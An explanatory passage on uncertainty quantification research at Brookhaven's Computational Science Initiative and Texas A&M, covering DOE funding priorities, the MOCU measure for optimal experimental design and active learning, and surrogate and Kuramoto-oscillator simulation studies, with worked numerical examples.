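# Uncertainty quantification and trustworthy machine learning at Brookhaven's Computational Science Initiative

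## The laboratory, its researchers and why DOE wants calibrated AI

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means estimating how far a model's output may be from the truth, and why. Scientists and engineers need it whenever they act on a model they cannot fully check, such as a simulation of a reactor, a forecast of load on the power grid or a neural network that ranks candidate drugs. Some of the American research on UQ comes from the Computational Science Initiative (CSI), the former computing research arm of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory in Upton, New York. With colleagues at Texas A&M University, CSI's researchers developed ways to measure how much a model's uncertainty worsens decisions based on it, and to choose experiments that reduce that effect.

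### From CSI to Computing and Data Sciences

For most of CSI's life, outside scientists came to Brookhaven mainly for its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together, its X-ray source, the National Synchrotron Light Source II, and its Center for Functional Nanomaterials. The laboratory also processes data from ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the European particle physics centre CERN. These facilities and ATLAS produce data faster than people can examine them, and the laboratory created CSI in response. *Brookhaven Lab Launches Computational Science Initiative*, the laboratory's announcement from October 2014, discusses "big data", a new Center for Data-Driven Discovery and partnerships with IBM Research and nearby universities, but does not mention UQ.

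*Computational Science at BNL*, a set of slides by Alexander from his time as CSI's deputy director, gives a different founding date, "Established December 2015". The two dates probably mark different events. In 2014 Robert Tribble, Brookhaven's deputy director for science and technology, was still developing the plan. December 2015 fits the start of the working organisation, which the laboratory first presented in January 2016 in *Brookhaven Lab Expands Computational Science Initiative*. It had Kerstin Kleese van Dam as director, a deputy, a chief scientist and component centres.

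By the time of Alexander's slides, CSI had nearly 90 staff and students and listed "Autonomous Optimal Experimental Design" among its key research initiatives. The laboratory has since expanded CSI into a larger directorate, Computing and Data Sciences. Nicholas D'Imperio, who ran CSI's Computational Science Laboratory in 2016, became the directorate's interim head in 2024 and its permanent head in 2026. He oversees 158 staff, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Nicholas D'Imperio Named Associate Laboratory Director for Computing and Data Sciences*.

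### The researchers

Francis Alexander, a physicist, joined CSI as deputy director in February 2017 after more than 20 years at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He was already working on UQ for predictions about complex systems, and on the design of experiments for a cancer project that DOE shared with the National Cancer Institute, according to the laboratory's *Francis Alexander Named Deputy Director of Brookhaven Lab's Computational Science Initiative*. He stayed until 2023. His profile page at Argonne National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in Illinois, now lists him as director for AI strategy and research with a national security focus (*Francis Joseph Alexander*).

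Byung-Jun Yoon is an electrical engineer who has taught at Texas A&M since 2008. From 2019 he also held a joint appointment at Brookhaven, as a scientist in CSI's Applied Mathematics Group. In the seminar abstract *Objective-Driven Optimal Experimental Design*, Yoon points out that modellers often cannot remove all the uncertainty in a complex system, so they should concentrate on the part that matters for the model's purpose. He takes his examples from systems biology, drug discovery and materials design.

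Nathan Urban and Anthony DeGennaro of Brookhaven also appear repeatedly in the research, as do Xiaoning Qian and Edward Dougherty, professors at Texas A&M. Brookhaven also has a Trustworthy AI Group.

### Uncertainty, experiments and calibration

In an invented example, a chemist has two candidate models for predicting the yield of a reaction. Model A predicts 10 grams, model B predicts 14, and no evidence yet favours either. Yields from repeated runs under identical conditions scatter around their average with a variance of 1.

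That scatter is aleatoric uncertainty: it comes from randomness in the system or the measurement, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The chemist's ignorance about which model is true is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. If Y stands for the yield and θ for the true model, the total variance of the forecast splits exactly into the two:

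Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | θ)) + Var(E(Y | θ))

The first term is the average scatter within a model, here 1. The second is the spread between the models' predictions. Each prediction lies 2 grams from their midpoint of 12, so the second term is 2 squared, or 4, and the total is 5.

The chemist's probabilities for the models before seeing new data, one half each, are the prior, and the probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each model's prior by the probability it assigned to the data that appeared, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose an X-ray measurement shows a certain peak with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. If the peak appears, the posterior for A is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the epistemic variance drops from 4 to 0.8 × 0.2 × 4² = 2.56. If the peak doesn't appear, the posterior for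 B is 0.8 and the epistemic variance drops by the same amount. The aleatoric variance stays at 1 in both cases.

So the chemist knows before booking time on the X-ray source that this measurement will cut the epistemic variance by 1.44. A less informative measurement, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would cut it by only 0.16. If both cost the same, the first is the better choice. Choosing the next experiment by calculating how much it is expected to help is called optimal experimental design (OED).

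If the chemist would run the reaction the same way under either model, finding out which one is true won't improve any decision, even if it greatly reduces the variance. The Brookhaven and Texas A&M researchers therefore mostly use another measure, the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU), which is roughly how much worse the result is expected to be when someone has to act without knowing the true model. Any such calculation also depends on the list of candidate models. If the real yield is 20 grams, both models are wrong, but Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between them.

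A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence each and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who planned for 10 errors gets 30. Bad luck is a poor explanation for this gap, because if each prediction independently had a 90% chance of being right, the number of correct ones would average 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. A result of 70 is more than six standard deviations below that average.

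Calibration differs from accuracy. If the same model had attached 70% confidence to the same 100 predictions, it would have been calibrated on them without getting any more of them right. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated but of little use. Calibration also depends on the kind of data a model is given, so a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not remain so when conditions change.

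A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation or calculation. It makes OED practical when a single run takes hours on a supercomputer, but it adds another source of error. Its user has to estimate how far the surrogate differs from the simulation, as well as how far the simulation differs from the real world.

### DOE's reasons

The most immediate reason Brookhaven wants calibrated AI is that experiments are expensive. Facilities such as the X-ray source cost a great deal to use, so scientists are under pressure to ask the most fruitful question first. Alexander told Dunaief in *BNL's Francis Alexander uses theory to improve experimental efficiency* about combining imperfect theory with existing data to "determine what experiments we should do next" and so reach a goal sooner with limited resources.

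Alexander's slides show the procedure as a loop. The researchers choose an operational objective and a set of mathematical models that could be true, estimate how much the uncertainty among those models hurts performance on the objective, run the experiment that should reduce that loss most, and update the set. He proposed using it to raise the biofuel yield of algae, map the phases of complex materials, allocate supercomputer time among biomolecular simulations, and plan which beam energies to run at the heavy ion collider. He presented these as example problems, without results.

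The fullest statement of the wider argument came out of a DOE workshop in January 2018, which Alexander helped to organise and more than 120 specialists attended. *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (Baker, Lee and colleagues, 2019) begins by contrasting scientific with commercial machine learning. Developers of image recognition know the right answers well enough to check the system, often during training, but in materials discovery or high-energy physics nobody knows the answer beforehand. Scientists who simulate physical systems with differential equations have long had a theory of when a calculation is stable and how large its error can be. Machine learning had no established equivalent, and the workshop's agenda was largely about building one. Three of its six research priorities, labelled "domain-aware", "interpretable" and "robust", were meant as foundations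 for the rest.

"Domain-aware" means that the model uses what scientists already know. Developers can impose a physical law as a hard constraint that training may not violate, impose it as a soft constraint that adds a penalty to the training objective, or build it into the form of the model. In the report's turbulence example, an ordinary neural network can give different predictions for the same flow when someone rotates the observer's axes, even though the physics does not depend on their orientation. Building this symmetry into the network prevents the error. Built-in knowledge should also reduce the data a model needs, which matters where each data point is an experiment. Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that machine learning would ever replace models based on physical mechanisms.

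As part of interpretability, Baker and colleagues asked for ways to explore high-dimensional data, inspect how a model reaches its output, and describe how two models differ. Users trust a physical model because they can see that it contains the right variables and laws. They cannot see this in deep networks, so Baker and colleagues judged such networks "insufficient for high-regret and safety-critical systems", however well they performed.

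"Robust" comes closest to UQ. Results should not depend on small disturbances in the training data, on modelling choices or on computational error. To show how far the field was from this, the report describes one machine learning group that spent nearly two months trying to reproduce another's findings and failed. It also says the usual test of quality, scoring the model on held-out data, is often heuristic. Workshop participants wanted quantitative estimates of prediction error, "including effective confidence bounds", for the people who make decisions with the output. Checking calibration would show whether such bounds hold.

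Much of the agenda's fourth priority, on data, concerns UQ. Scientific data are often noisy, incomplete and unrepresentative, with gaps in the range of conditions that interests the researcher. The statistical remedy is to find all the models with significant probability rather than the single best-fitting one. The agenda acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation when a model has very many parameters. For scarce data, it points to OED and to active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which training examples to have labelled.

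All this was nonbinding advice on what research to fund. ExaLearn was one project with similar aims that DOE did fund. Alexander led the project, in which eight national laboratories developed machine learning software for exascale computers, which can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. Alexander, Ang and colleagues, in *Co-design Center for Exascale Machine Learning Technologies (ExaLearn)*, call the team's focus on verification, validation and UQ "key to success" and list among the properties of its software that "uncertainty is quantified in a predictive manner". DeGennaro and Yoon are among the Brookhaven co-authors.

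ExaLearn's cosmology surrogate shows why the researchers cared about uncertainty. Simulating a universe takes enormous computing time, so the team trained a generative network on more than 10,000 simulations to produce new maps of matter directly. Early versions handled the faint filaments and voids that make up most of a map reasonably well but had trouble with the rare, very bright pixels. A surrogate can evidently look right over most of its output and still fail on rare extremes. The team improved the results by giving the network a second copy of each map on a different brightness scale and penalising it when the mix of large and small structures differed from that in the simulations. After that, the brightness statistics of generated and simulated maps matched closely. This is a good sign, but these statistics describe a collection of maps and don't show how reliable any one prediction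 is. The team wrote that much work remained before anyone could treat such surrogates as unbiased replacements for simulations.

### From aspiration to funding condition?

Alexander had moved to Argonne by the time he gave a keynote on the subject on 12 February 2025. Alexander (2025), in *AI Initiatives and Decision Making at Scale*, extended the argument from experiments to public decisions, such as how to develop vaccines against a new disease or manage an outbreak without overwhelming hospitals or severely damaging the economy. Such decisions are urgent, but often no predictive theory exists and the data are scarce, noisy, indirect and costly to collect. He argued that machine learning had become good at prediction but did not yet offer decisions with performance guarantees, and that people would not adopt it where the consequences are serious without them. He wanted a DOE-led programme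 to supply these guarantees and "quantified uncertainty" for the system's recommendations.

The slides are a pitch, asserting that no other agency is as well placed as DOE. They offer examples but no figures on how often decisions go wrong because a model did not report its uncertainty. In the most useful passage, Alexander listed things that would make the most advanced AI models more useful to science, among them that they "provide uncertainty for responses", and asked how many of these would come anyway as industry progressed and which would "need forcing".

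DOE has since gained strong leverage through the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI that began with an executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as "building the world's most powerful scientific platform". Brookhaven contributes to the platform and works on many of the mission's 26 national challenges. The results the laboratory highlights on its page *Artificial Intelligence* are mostly about speed: a grid model more than 100 times faster than traditional simulation, and materials experiments that take days instead of months, "with over 99% accuracy". As in the chemist's case, an accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model is well calibrated.

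In March 2026 DOE opened a $293 million call for proposals, announced in *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). *The Genesis Mission*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln notice for the university's own applicants, gives the number of focus areas as 99, and DOE lists a closing date of 17 December 2026 in its own *The Genesis Mission* (2026). In October the department reported 297 projects in the first year's cohort in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's current name for AI.

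The emphasis on uncertainty quantification (UQ) in the Department of Energy's funding call, *DE FOA 0003612*, varies by focus area. In the power grid area titled "Uncertainty Quantification", DOE asks teams to trace the sources of uncertainty in planning and operating models and find out how AI can increase or reduce it. In the area on trustworthy AI for scientific software, DOE wants tools that provide UQ "to guide risk-aware decision-making" because, in its view, commercial coding assistants cannot yet produce results with verified correctness and stated uncertainty. For nuclear energy, DOE asks for rigorous "verification and validation" and human oversight. This is related to UQ but doesn't necessarily require it, since a team can validate a model against test data without having it estimate the uncertainty of its outputs.

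Elsewhere the pressure to quantify uncertainty is weak. The focus area on AI agents for chemical manufacturing, for example, does not mention uncertainty. Reviewers must ask whether each proposal's models are "robust and adequately detailed" and whether the team has identified the risks. For applied projects, they must also ask whether the tests represent realistic operating conditions. A strict reviewer could mark down a proposal without error bars on those grounds, but the questions on technical approach, team, commercial potential and budget do not mention UQ by name. An amendment in April added a small number of reviewer questions for one class of larger applied projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), and these may touch on UQ.

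The first phase of funding mainly rewards speed and predictive power. Teams must show "AI advantage", and DOE's examples of success include better predictions, faster discovery and performance that improves with more data or computing. Teams may propose their own measures, so a team could ask to be judged on calibration. This evidence suggests that UQ is required in a few focus areas and is an aspiration in most of the others.

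## Theory: choosing experiments by what uncertainty costs

With MOCU, the chemist can quantify how much the X-ray measurement would improve the decision about how to run the reaction. Yoon, Qian and Dougherty (2013) introduced it at Texas A&M in *Quantifying the Objective Cost of Uncertainty in Complex Dynamical Systems*, six years before Yoon was appointed at Brookhaven. They proposed to measure uncertainty by "the expected increase of the operational cost that it induces", and tried the idea on intervening in a gene network that biologists only partly understand.

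### The definition of MOCU

Boluki, Qian and Dougherty (2018), also from Texas A&M, give the general definition in *Experimental Design via Generalized Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty*. The definition starts from an uncertainty class, the set of models θ that could be true, with a prior probability for each. The user lists the available actions, such as drug treatments, filters for a noisy signal or classifiers, and states the cost C(θ, a) of taking action a when model θ is true.

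Every model has a best action, a(θ), which costs least if that model is true. Someone who doesn't know the true model can't pick it out, and takes the robust action a* instead, the one with the lowest expected cost over the whole class. MOCU is the expected difference between the two costs:

MOCU = E(C(θ, a*) − C(θ, a(θ)))

The difference is never negative, because no action costs less than a(θ) when θ is true. MOCU is zero only if the robust action is also the best action for every model with positive probability.

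Suppose someone must choose between actions A and B without knowing two quantities, u and v. The quantity u is 0 or 1 with equal chance and has no effect on cost. The quantity v is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Action A costs nothing if v = 0 and 10 if v = 1, while B always costs 4. The expected cost of A is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so A is the robust action. Someone who knew v would take A when v = 0 and B when v = 1, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. MOCU is therefore 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

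Entropy is the standard general measure of uncertainty. A fair coin such as u has 1 bit of entropy, the most a yes-or-no quantity can have, and v has 0.72 bits. A researcher who wanted to remove as much entropy as possible would therefore measure u, which saves nothing, even though measuring v saves 1.2.

Most experiments give imperfect answers, so the general rule allows for several possible results. For each result, the researcher updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, finds the new robust action and calculates the remaining MOCU. Averaging over the results gives the expected remaining MOCU, and Boluki and colleagues choose the experiment that makes it lowest. The term for the best actions, E(C(θ, a(θ))), has the same average before and after any experiment, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rule therefore selects the experiment after which the robust action has the lowest expected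 cost. The nested averages can take a lot of computing, which *Resource-Constrained Optimal Experimental Design* (2020) tries to reduce with surrogate models.

Here is the rule applied to four possible experiments, two of them imperfect tests of v:

| Experiment | Expected entropy removed (bits) | Expected remaining MOCU |
|---|---|---|
| Measure u exactly | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Measure v exactly | 0.72 | 0 |
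| Test v, right 90% of the time | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Test v, right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 1.20 |

B is the better action when the probability that v = 1 exceeds 0.4. A positive result from the 90% test raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.69, so the researcher would take B. A positive result from the 60% test raises it only to 0.27, so the researcher would take A whatever the result, and the test saves nothing.

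### Older relatives

Decision analysts have long called the 1.2 in this example the expected value of perfect information, the most a decision-maker should pay to learn the truth before acting. Its formula is the same as MOCU's, and the expected fall in MOCU from an experiment is the expected value of sample information. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (Tan, Du and Buntine, 2023) points out the similarity, and Boluki and colleagues place MOCU within a scheme that the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1972. Yoon, Qian and Dougherty mainly added a way of using the idea in science and engineering. They put the uncertainty in the model of the physical or biological system, and the action is something an engineer designs to work on that system.

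Boluki and colleagues also proved that two popular experimental design methods are special cases of MOCU-based design. Knowledge Gradient helps a researcher find the best of several alternatives, such as candidate materials, from noisy measurements of their rewards. It assumes that uncertainty about the rewards follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If cost is minus the reward, the robust action is to choose the alternative with the highest expected reward. The expected fall in MOCU is then the expected rise in that highest value, which is the Knowledge Gradient formula. Efficient Global Optimization follows if the measurements have no noise and the researcher's final choice is limited to alternatives already measured. The expected fall in MOCU is then the expected amount by which the next measurement beats the best one so far.

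MOCU is more flexible than either because an experiment doesn't have to be a trial of one of the actions. To show the advantage of modelling the underlying system, Boluki and colleagues simulated a search for the highest point of a noisy quadratic curve among 20 inputs. Each run started with four random measurements, and each method then chose five more. Over 1,000 runs, MOCU led to better picks of the highest point than Knowledge Gradient from the first chosen measurement onwards. But the MOCU calculation used the fact that the curve was quadratic, while Knowledge Gradient used a more general statistical model fitted to a few points. The result therefore mostly shows the value of knowing the form of the curve. Under Knowledge Gradient's own assumptions, the two methods choose the same experiments.

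### Why looking one label ahead can stall

*Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier* (Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021), from Texas A&M and Brookhaven's CSI, applies MOCU to active learning, where each experiment obtains the label of one example. The action is a classifier, and its cost is the probability of a wrong label. The robust action assigns each input the class with the highest probability, averaged over the models. Zhao and colleagues showed that choosing labels by the expected reduction in MOCU is equivalent to an existing method, expected loss reduction (ELR). ELR is the best possible strategy when the user can obtain only one more label, but it may stall when the user can obtain many.

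Suppose two models give an input probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 of belonging to class 1, and the user assigns the models probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, respectively. The average probability of class 1 is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.53, so the robust action is to predict class 1. If the second model is true, this prediction is wrong 60% of the time, while predicting the other class would be wrong 40% of the time. MOCU, the expected increase in error from not knowing which model is true, is therefore 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07.

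A label of class 1 would raise the probability of the 0.6 model to 0.74, and a label of class 0 would lower it to 0.55. Both are above one half, so the user would keep predicting class 1 either way. MOCU would become 0.053 after a label of class 1 and 0.089 after a label of class 0. The average of these values, weighted by the labels' probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, is exactly the current MOCU of 0.07, so the label looks worthless. But two labels of class 0 in a row, which have a 23% chance of appearing, would lower the probability of the 0.6 model to 0.45 and change the prediction. The 60% test of v has the same problem, because three positive results in a row would justify switching to B but no single result would.

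The cause is the shape of MOCU. Plotted against the probability of the 0.6 model, MOCU rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 0.1 at one half, where the prediction switches, then falls in a straight line back to 0. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new probabilities average to the current one. If they all lie on the same side of the peak, their MOCU values also average to the current MOCU, so the expected benefit is zero. This can happen because MOCU is concave but not strictly concave. A strictly concave function curves everywhere, so its average over two different points is always lower than its value at their average, and any label that shifts the probabilities would have a positive expected benefit.

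When no label in the pool appears to have any value, ELR can only choose at random. Boluki and colleagues had suggested ending a series of experiments once the expected reduction in MOCU falls below a threshold, but a user who followed that advice here would stop too soon.

### Weighted MOCU and Soft MOCU

Zhao and colleagues' first repair, weighted MOCU, curves the straight sides of the tent. It replaces each input's contribution to MOCU, K, with (1 − cK)K, where the user sets c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the measure in the two-model example starts at 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651 and falls to an expected 0.0648 after one label. The benefit is tiny but no longer zero, so the algorithm can again rank the candidates. Inputs on which all the models predict the same class have K = 0 and still contribute nothing. A small c preserves more of ELR's fast start, while a large c gives more weight to long-term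 benefits.

The second repair appears in Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty*. For any input, MOCU is the expected highest class probability if the user knew the true model, minus the highest class probability after averaging over the models. Taking the highest of the averaged probabilities is what produces the straight sides. Soft MOCU replaces that maximum with a smooth approximation,

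(1/k) log Σ exp(k p(y))

where p(y) is the averaged probability of class y and the sum runs over the classes. The larger k is, the closer the approximation. With k = 10, one label in the two-model example has an expected benefit of about 0.0015. The price is that Soft MOCU can also assign value to labels that won't affect any prediction, because its expected benefit disappears only when a label would leave the models' probabilities unchanged.

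The group proved that, for both measures, MOCU falls to zero with probability 1 as the number of labels grows without limit, which leaves the user with the best classifier for the true model. The proofs assume a finite set of candidate examples and a finite set of models that includes the true one, with a positive prior probability on it. The Soft MOCU theorem covers any number of classes, but the weighted MOCU theorem covers only two. With three classes, a label can shift probability between the two less likely ones and leave K unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues give an example in which weighted MOCU stalls for this reason.

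Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence. Both also require that the user can label the same example repeatedly, whereas the general procedure in the weighted MOCU paper removes each example from the pool after one label. Repeated labeling suits noisy laboratory measurements, which a scientist can repeat, better than a fixed dataset.

### The tests

The group compared its methods with random choice, ELR and Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which selects the label that gives the most information about the model's parameters. One simulated problem had a single input from −4 to 4. The models disagreed most about the probabilities near the two ends, but agreed on which class was more likely there. BALD used its early labels at the ends, where they couldn't improve the classifier. ELR mostly used labels in the middle and did best at first, then became inefficient after about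 100 labels as some of the 1,000 runs stalled.

Soft MOCU's results on this problem depended on k. Over 500 runs of 300 labels each, k = 1 gave results close to BALD's. With k = 10 or 100, Soft MOCU started almost as well as ELR and finished ahead of both methods. With k = 10,000, it was so close to ordinary MOCU that it deteriorated in the same way. Users therefore have to choose a sensible k without guidance from the theorem.

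Weighted MOCU did best on a two-dimensional problem in which 30% of the labels in a central block were wrong. ELR did well there at first but poorly after 200 labels. On a three-class problem, weighted MOCU only matched BALD.

The evidence from real data is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues used records of 403 students, divided into 16 groups by two measures of study and exam performance, and had the methods learn whether each group's knowledge was high or low. In the main test of weighted MOCU, they deliberately gave the methods a prior that favored the wrong answer in half of the groups. ELR got stuck, and weighted MOCU needed fewer labels than any other method. With a uniform prior or one that favored the right answer, plain ELR did best, with weighted MOCU close behind. The test of Soft MOCU on the same records also used a misleading prior in half of the groups. In a separate test on pairs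 of similar-looking printed letters, ELR led for the first few labels and weighted MOCU led afterwards. The repairs are thus most useful to someone who has a poor prior or can collect many labels.

### Scoring probabilities instead of labels

*Diversity Enhanced Active Learning with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Tan, Du and Buntine, 2021) avoids the stall by changing the cost. A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score only if they state the true probabilities. One such rule, the Brier score, uses the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Such a rule makes the measure of uncertainty strictly concave from the start, and the user has no c or k to set. In the two-model example, one label has an expected benefit of about 0.0007 under the Brier score.

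This also leads the algorithm to favor experiments that improve the predicted probabilities, even for inputs whose class is not in doubt. That helps users who need calibrated probabilities but wastes experiments for users who need only the class.

Tan and colleagues tested the approach on four collections of text with a small language model, starting from 26 labelled texts. When they acquired labels in batches of 50, their two scoring-rule methods almost always outperformed weighted MOCU and the other methods tested. They also found that acquiring labels in varied batches of 5 or 10 worked better than acquiring them one at a time, and concluded that looking one step ahead is "only greedy, and not optimal". Preventing the stall evidently doesn't remove all the drawbacks of looking only one step ahead.

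### What the user has to supply

A MOCU calculation can mislead if the stated cost is wrong. If B cost 12 instead of 4, A would be the better action whatever the value of v, and measuring v would be useless. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, measured how much harm the wrong cost can do. Like the MOCU researchers, they choose data so that the best action afterwards has the lowest expected cost, a principle they trace to work on decisions from the 1960s and 1970s. They add a formula for a broad family of costs, including squared error, for which the best action is a weighted average. The formula removes the need to search for the best action after every possible result. It doesn't cover plain classification error, where the best action is to name the most probable class.

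In one of their experiments, the algorithm chose 25 measurements of a curve. One version was designed to minimise ordinary squared error, and another to minimise a weighted squared error that counted mistakes more heavily where the curve was high. The weighted error was 72 for the version designed to minimise it, 107 for the other version and 343 for random choice. The ordinary squared error was 0.34 for the version designed to minimise it, 0.92 for random choice and 1.59 for the other version. Designing for the wrong error measure was therefore worse than choosing at random when judged by ordinary squared error, but far better when judged by weighted error.

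Many users have several goals and no agreed way of trading them off. *Quantifying the Multi-Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (Yoon, Qian and Dougherty, 2021) addresses this by combining the costs using weights that add up to 1, calculating MOCU for each set of weights and averaging the results. In one example, a designer wants to minimise two bowl-shaped functions without knowing how steep they are. If both bowls have their lowest point in the same place, that point is the best choice whatever their steepness, so MOCU is zero however large the variance of the steepness. If the lowest points are apart, the best compromise depends on the steepness, and MOCU is positive.

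Yoon and colleagues also applied the measure to a model of the genes that control cell division, with two goals for treatment. They hid between one and eight of the model's 35 regulatory links at random, 500 times for each number. MOCU rose with the number of hidden links, but its median stayed below its mean, which suggests that a few links matter much more than the rest and that biologists should study those first. Someone still has to decide how likely each set of weights is before averaging over them.

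The prior matters as much as the cost. If the probability that v = 1 were 0.02 instead of 0.2, MOCU would fall from 1.2 to 0.12, and an experiment costing 1 would no longer be worthwhile. Yoon and colleagues recommend building the prior from existing scientific knowledge, or using a uniform prior if there is no such knowledge. But a uniform prior is not neutral, since in this example it would raise the probability that v = 1 to 0.5, make B the robust action and raise MOCU to 2.

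More data can correct a poor prior if that prior gives the true model some probability, but not an uncertainty class that omits the true model. Suppose v could also be 2, in which case A would cost 100, but nobody had considered this value. If the instrument registered a 2 as a 0, the researcher would calculate a MOCU of zero and confidently choose A. A distribution shift can cause the same failure if no model in the class describes the new conditions. The convergence theorems exclude such cases by assumption, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that for their real datasets the class contains no true model, only models that best approximate the data. A MOCU of zero therefore means that the same action is optimal under every model still considered possible, though all of those models may be wrong.

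## Simulation studies: choosing experiments and screening candidates

A MOCU calculation needs the cost of every action under every model in the uncertainty class. With two actions and two possible values of v, that meant four numbers. An engineer choosing among 64 wing shapes, with 64 possible settings for the turbulence part of the simulation, would need to run 4,096 flow simulations before picking an experiment. At an hour each on one computer, they would take 171 days. The simulation studies from Brookhaven and Texas A&M therefore mostly test how much worse the choices become when a fast approximation replaces the full calculation.

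### Estimating most of the costs

In *Resource-Constrained Optimal Experimental Design*, DeGennaro and Alexander of CSI compute a few dozen of the costs and estimate the rest with a Gaussian process surrogate. This statistical method gives more probability to functions that fit the computed costs, then averages over all the functions. It also supplies error bounds, but they use only the averages, so the MOCU calculation treats the estimated costs as exact.

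The procedure starts by fitting a rough surrogate to 32 computed costs, scattered across the actions and the plausible models. The researcher uses the surrogate to choose experiments and updates the probabilities after each one. Once the variance of the unknown quantity has fallen to a preset fraction of its starting value, the program computes more costs near the models that are still plausible. To decide where, it leaves out, one at a time, the computed costs within the central 68% of the updated distribution, refits the surrogate and records how far the estimates move. It then adds eight costs at random points around the one whose removal moved the estimates most. It can do this twice, for a total of at most 48 costs.

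DeGennaro and Alexander designed their first test problem to be hard for a surrogate. Its invented cost function, with 64 models and 64 actions, has a long valley of fairly low costs and a separate small pit with the lowest cost. The true model lies at the pit, which 32 scattered points can easily miss. Each of 16 possible experiments was a noisy yes-or-no test of whether the unknown quantity was near a given value. They ran each of three methods 128 times: full MOCU with all 4,096 costs, a static surrogate with 48, and the refined surrogate with 32 to 48.

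With all three methods, the probabilities settled on the true model at about the same speed, but the quality of the chosen action differed greatly. The refined surrogate began to beat the static one after about 100 experiments, by which point refinement had usually started. Full MOCU needed only about a tenth as many experiments to match the result the refined surrogate reached after 256. Its advantage evidently came more from having accurate costs when choosing the action than from choosing more informative experiments. None of the three methods chose experiments at random, so the test measures how much worse the surrogate does than full MOCU, but not how much OED improves on random selection.

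Which method is better depends on the resources an experiment requires. The refined surrogate saved about 4,050 cost calculations but used about 230 more experiments. On these rough figures, it uses fewer resources overall if an experiment requires less than about 18 times the resources of a cost calculation. It would suit a researcher with slow simulations and an archive of existing measurements. Full MOCU would be better for someone who has to make and test a new material for every data point. The refined surrogate is therefore less suited to Brookhaven, whose experiments are expensive.

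In the second test problem, the researcher had two models of the costs, an accurate one and a rougher one that took less computation. The rougher model could not distinguish the pit from the valley. The refined surrogate used the rougher model for its first 32 points and the accurate model for at most 16 more, while the static surrogate had 48 accurate points. The refined surrogate still led to better actions after about 128 experiments, which suggests that a few accurate calculations in the right place can be more useful than many spread evenly.

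The third problem was a chain of 16 masses joined by springs of uncertain stiffness. The task was to find the frequency at which pushing the first mass moves the whole chain most. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but this time the static surrogate had only 32 points while the refined one had 32 to 48, so some of the refined surrogate's lead may have come from extra data. DeGennaro and Alexander also calculated each cost relative to the best possible result for that stiffness, which they admit a real user could not do. They describe the problem as a first step towards physical systems and leave complex real-world design to future work.

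### Synchronising oscillators

Yoon and his colleagues ran a longer series of tests on Kuramoto oscillators, a standard mathematical model of things that fall into a common rhythm, such as flashing fireflies, brain cells or the power sources in a small electricity grid. Each oscillator i has a phase φᵢ, its position in its cycle. On its own it would advance at a natural frequency ωᵢ, but the others pull on it:

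dφᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ)

The sum runs over the other oscillators j, and aᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between i and j. If the couplings are strong enough, all the oscillators end up at the same frequency. In a small grid, failure to synchronise corresponds to a power cut.

Hong, Kwon and Yoon defined the task in 2021. An engineer knows the oscillators' natural frequencies but only a range for each coupling strength, and can add a control oscillator that pulls equally on all the others. A stronger pull takes more power, so the cost is the strength of the pull. The robust action is the weakest pull that synchronises every system in the uncertainty class, which fits the general definition if a failure to synchronise is given infinite cost. MOCU is then the average amount by which this pull exceeds the weakest one that would synchronise the true system.

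In each experiment, the engineer isolates two oscillators and watches whether they synchronise unaided. They do so exactly when their coupling is at least half the difference between their natural frequencies. In the test with five oscillators, the first two had frequencies of −2.5 and −0.67 and a coupling somewhere between 0.78 and 1.05. Half the frequency difference is 0.92, so the coupling is between 0.92 and 1.05 if the pair synchronises, and between 0.78 and 0.92 if it doesn't.

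Five oscillators form ten pairs, and the experiment on each pair has two possible results. For each result, the original method draws 20,480 systems at random and searches for the weakest sufficient pull in each, solving the equations again at every step. Choosing one experiment therefore takes more than 400,000 searches, or 860,000 with seven oscillators. *Accelerating Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Synchronization of Uncertain Kuramoto Oscillator Model* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports that this took 650 seconds for five oscillators and 3,171 for seven, even with a graphics processor handling many systems at once.

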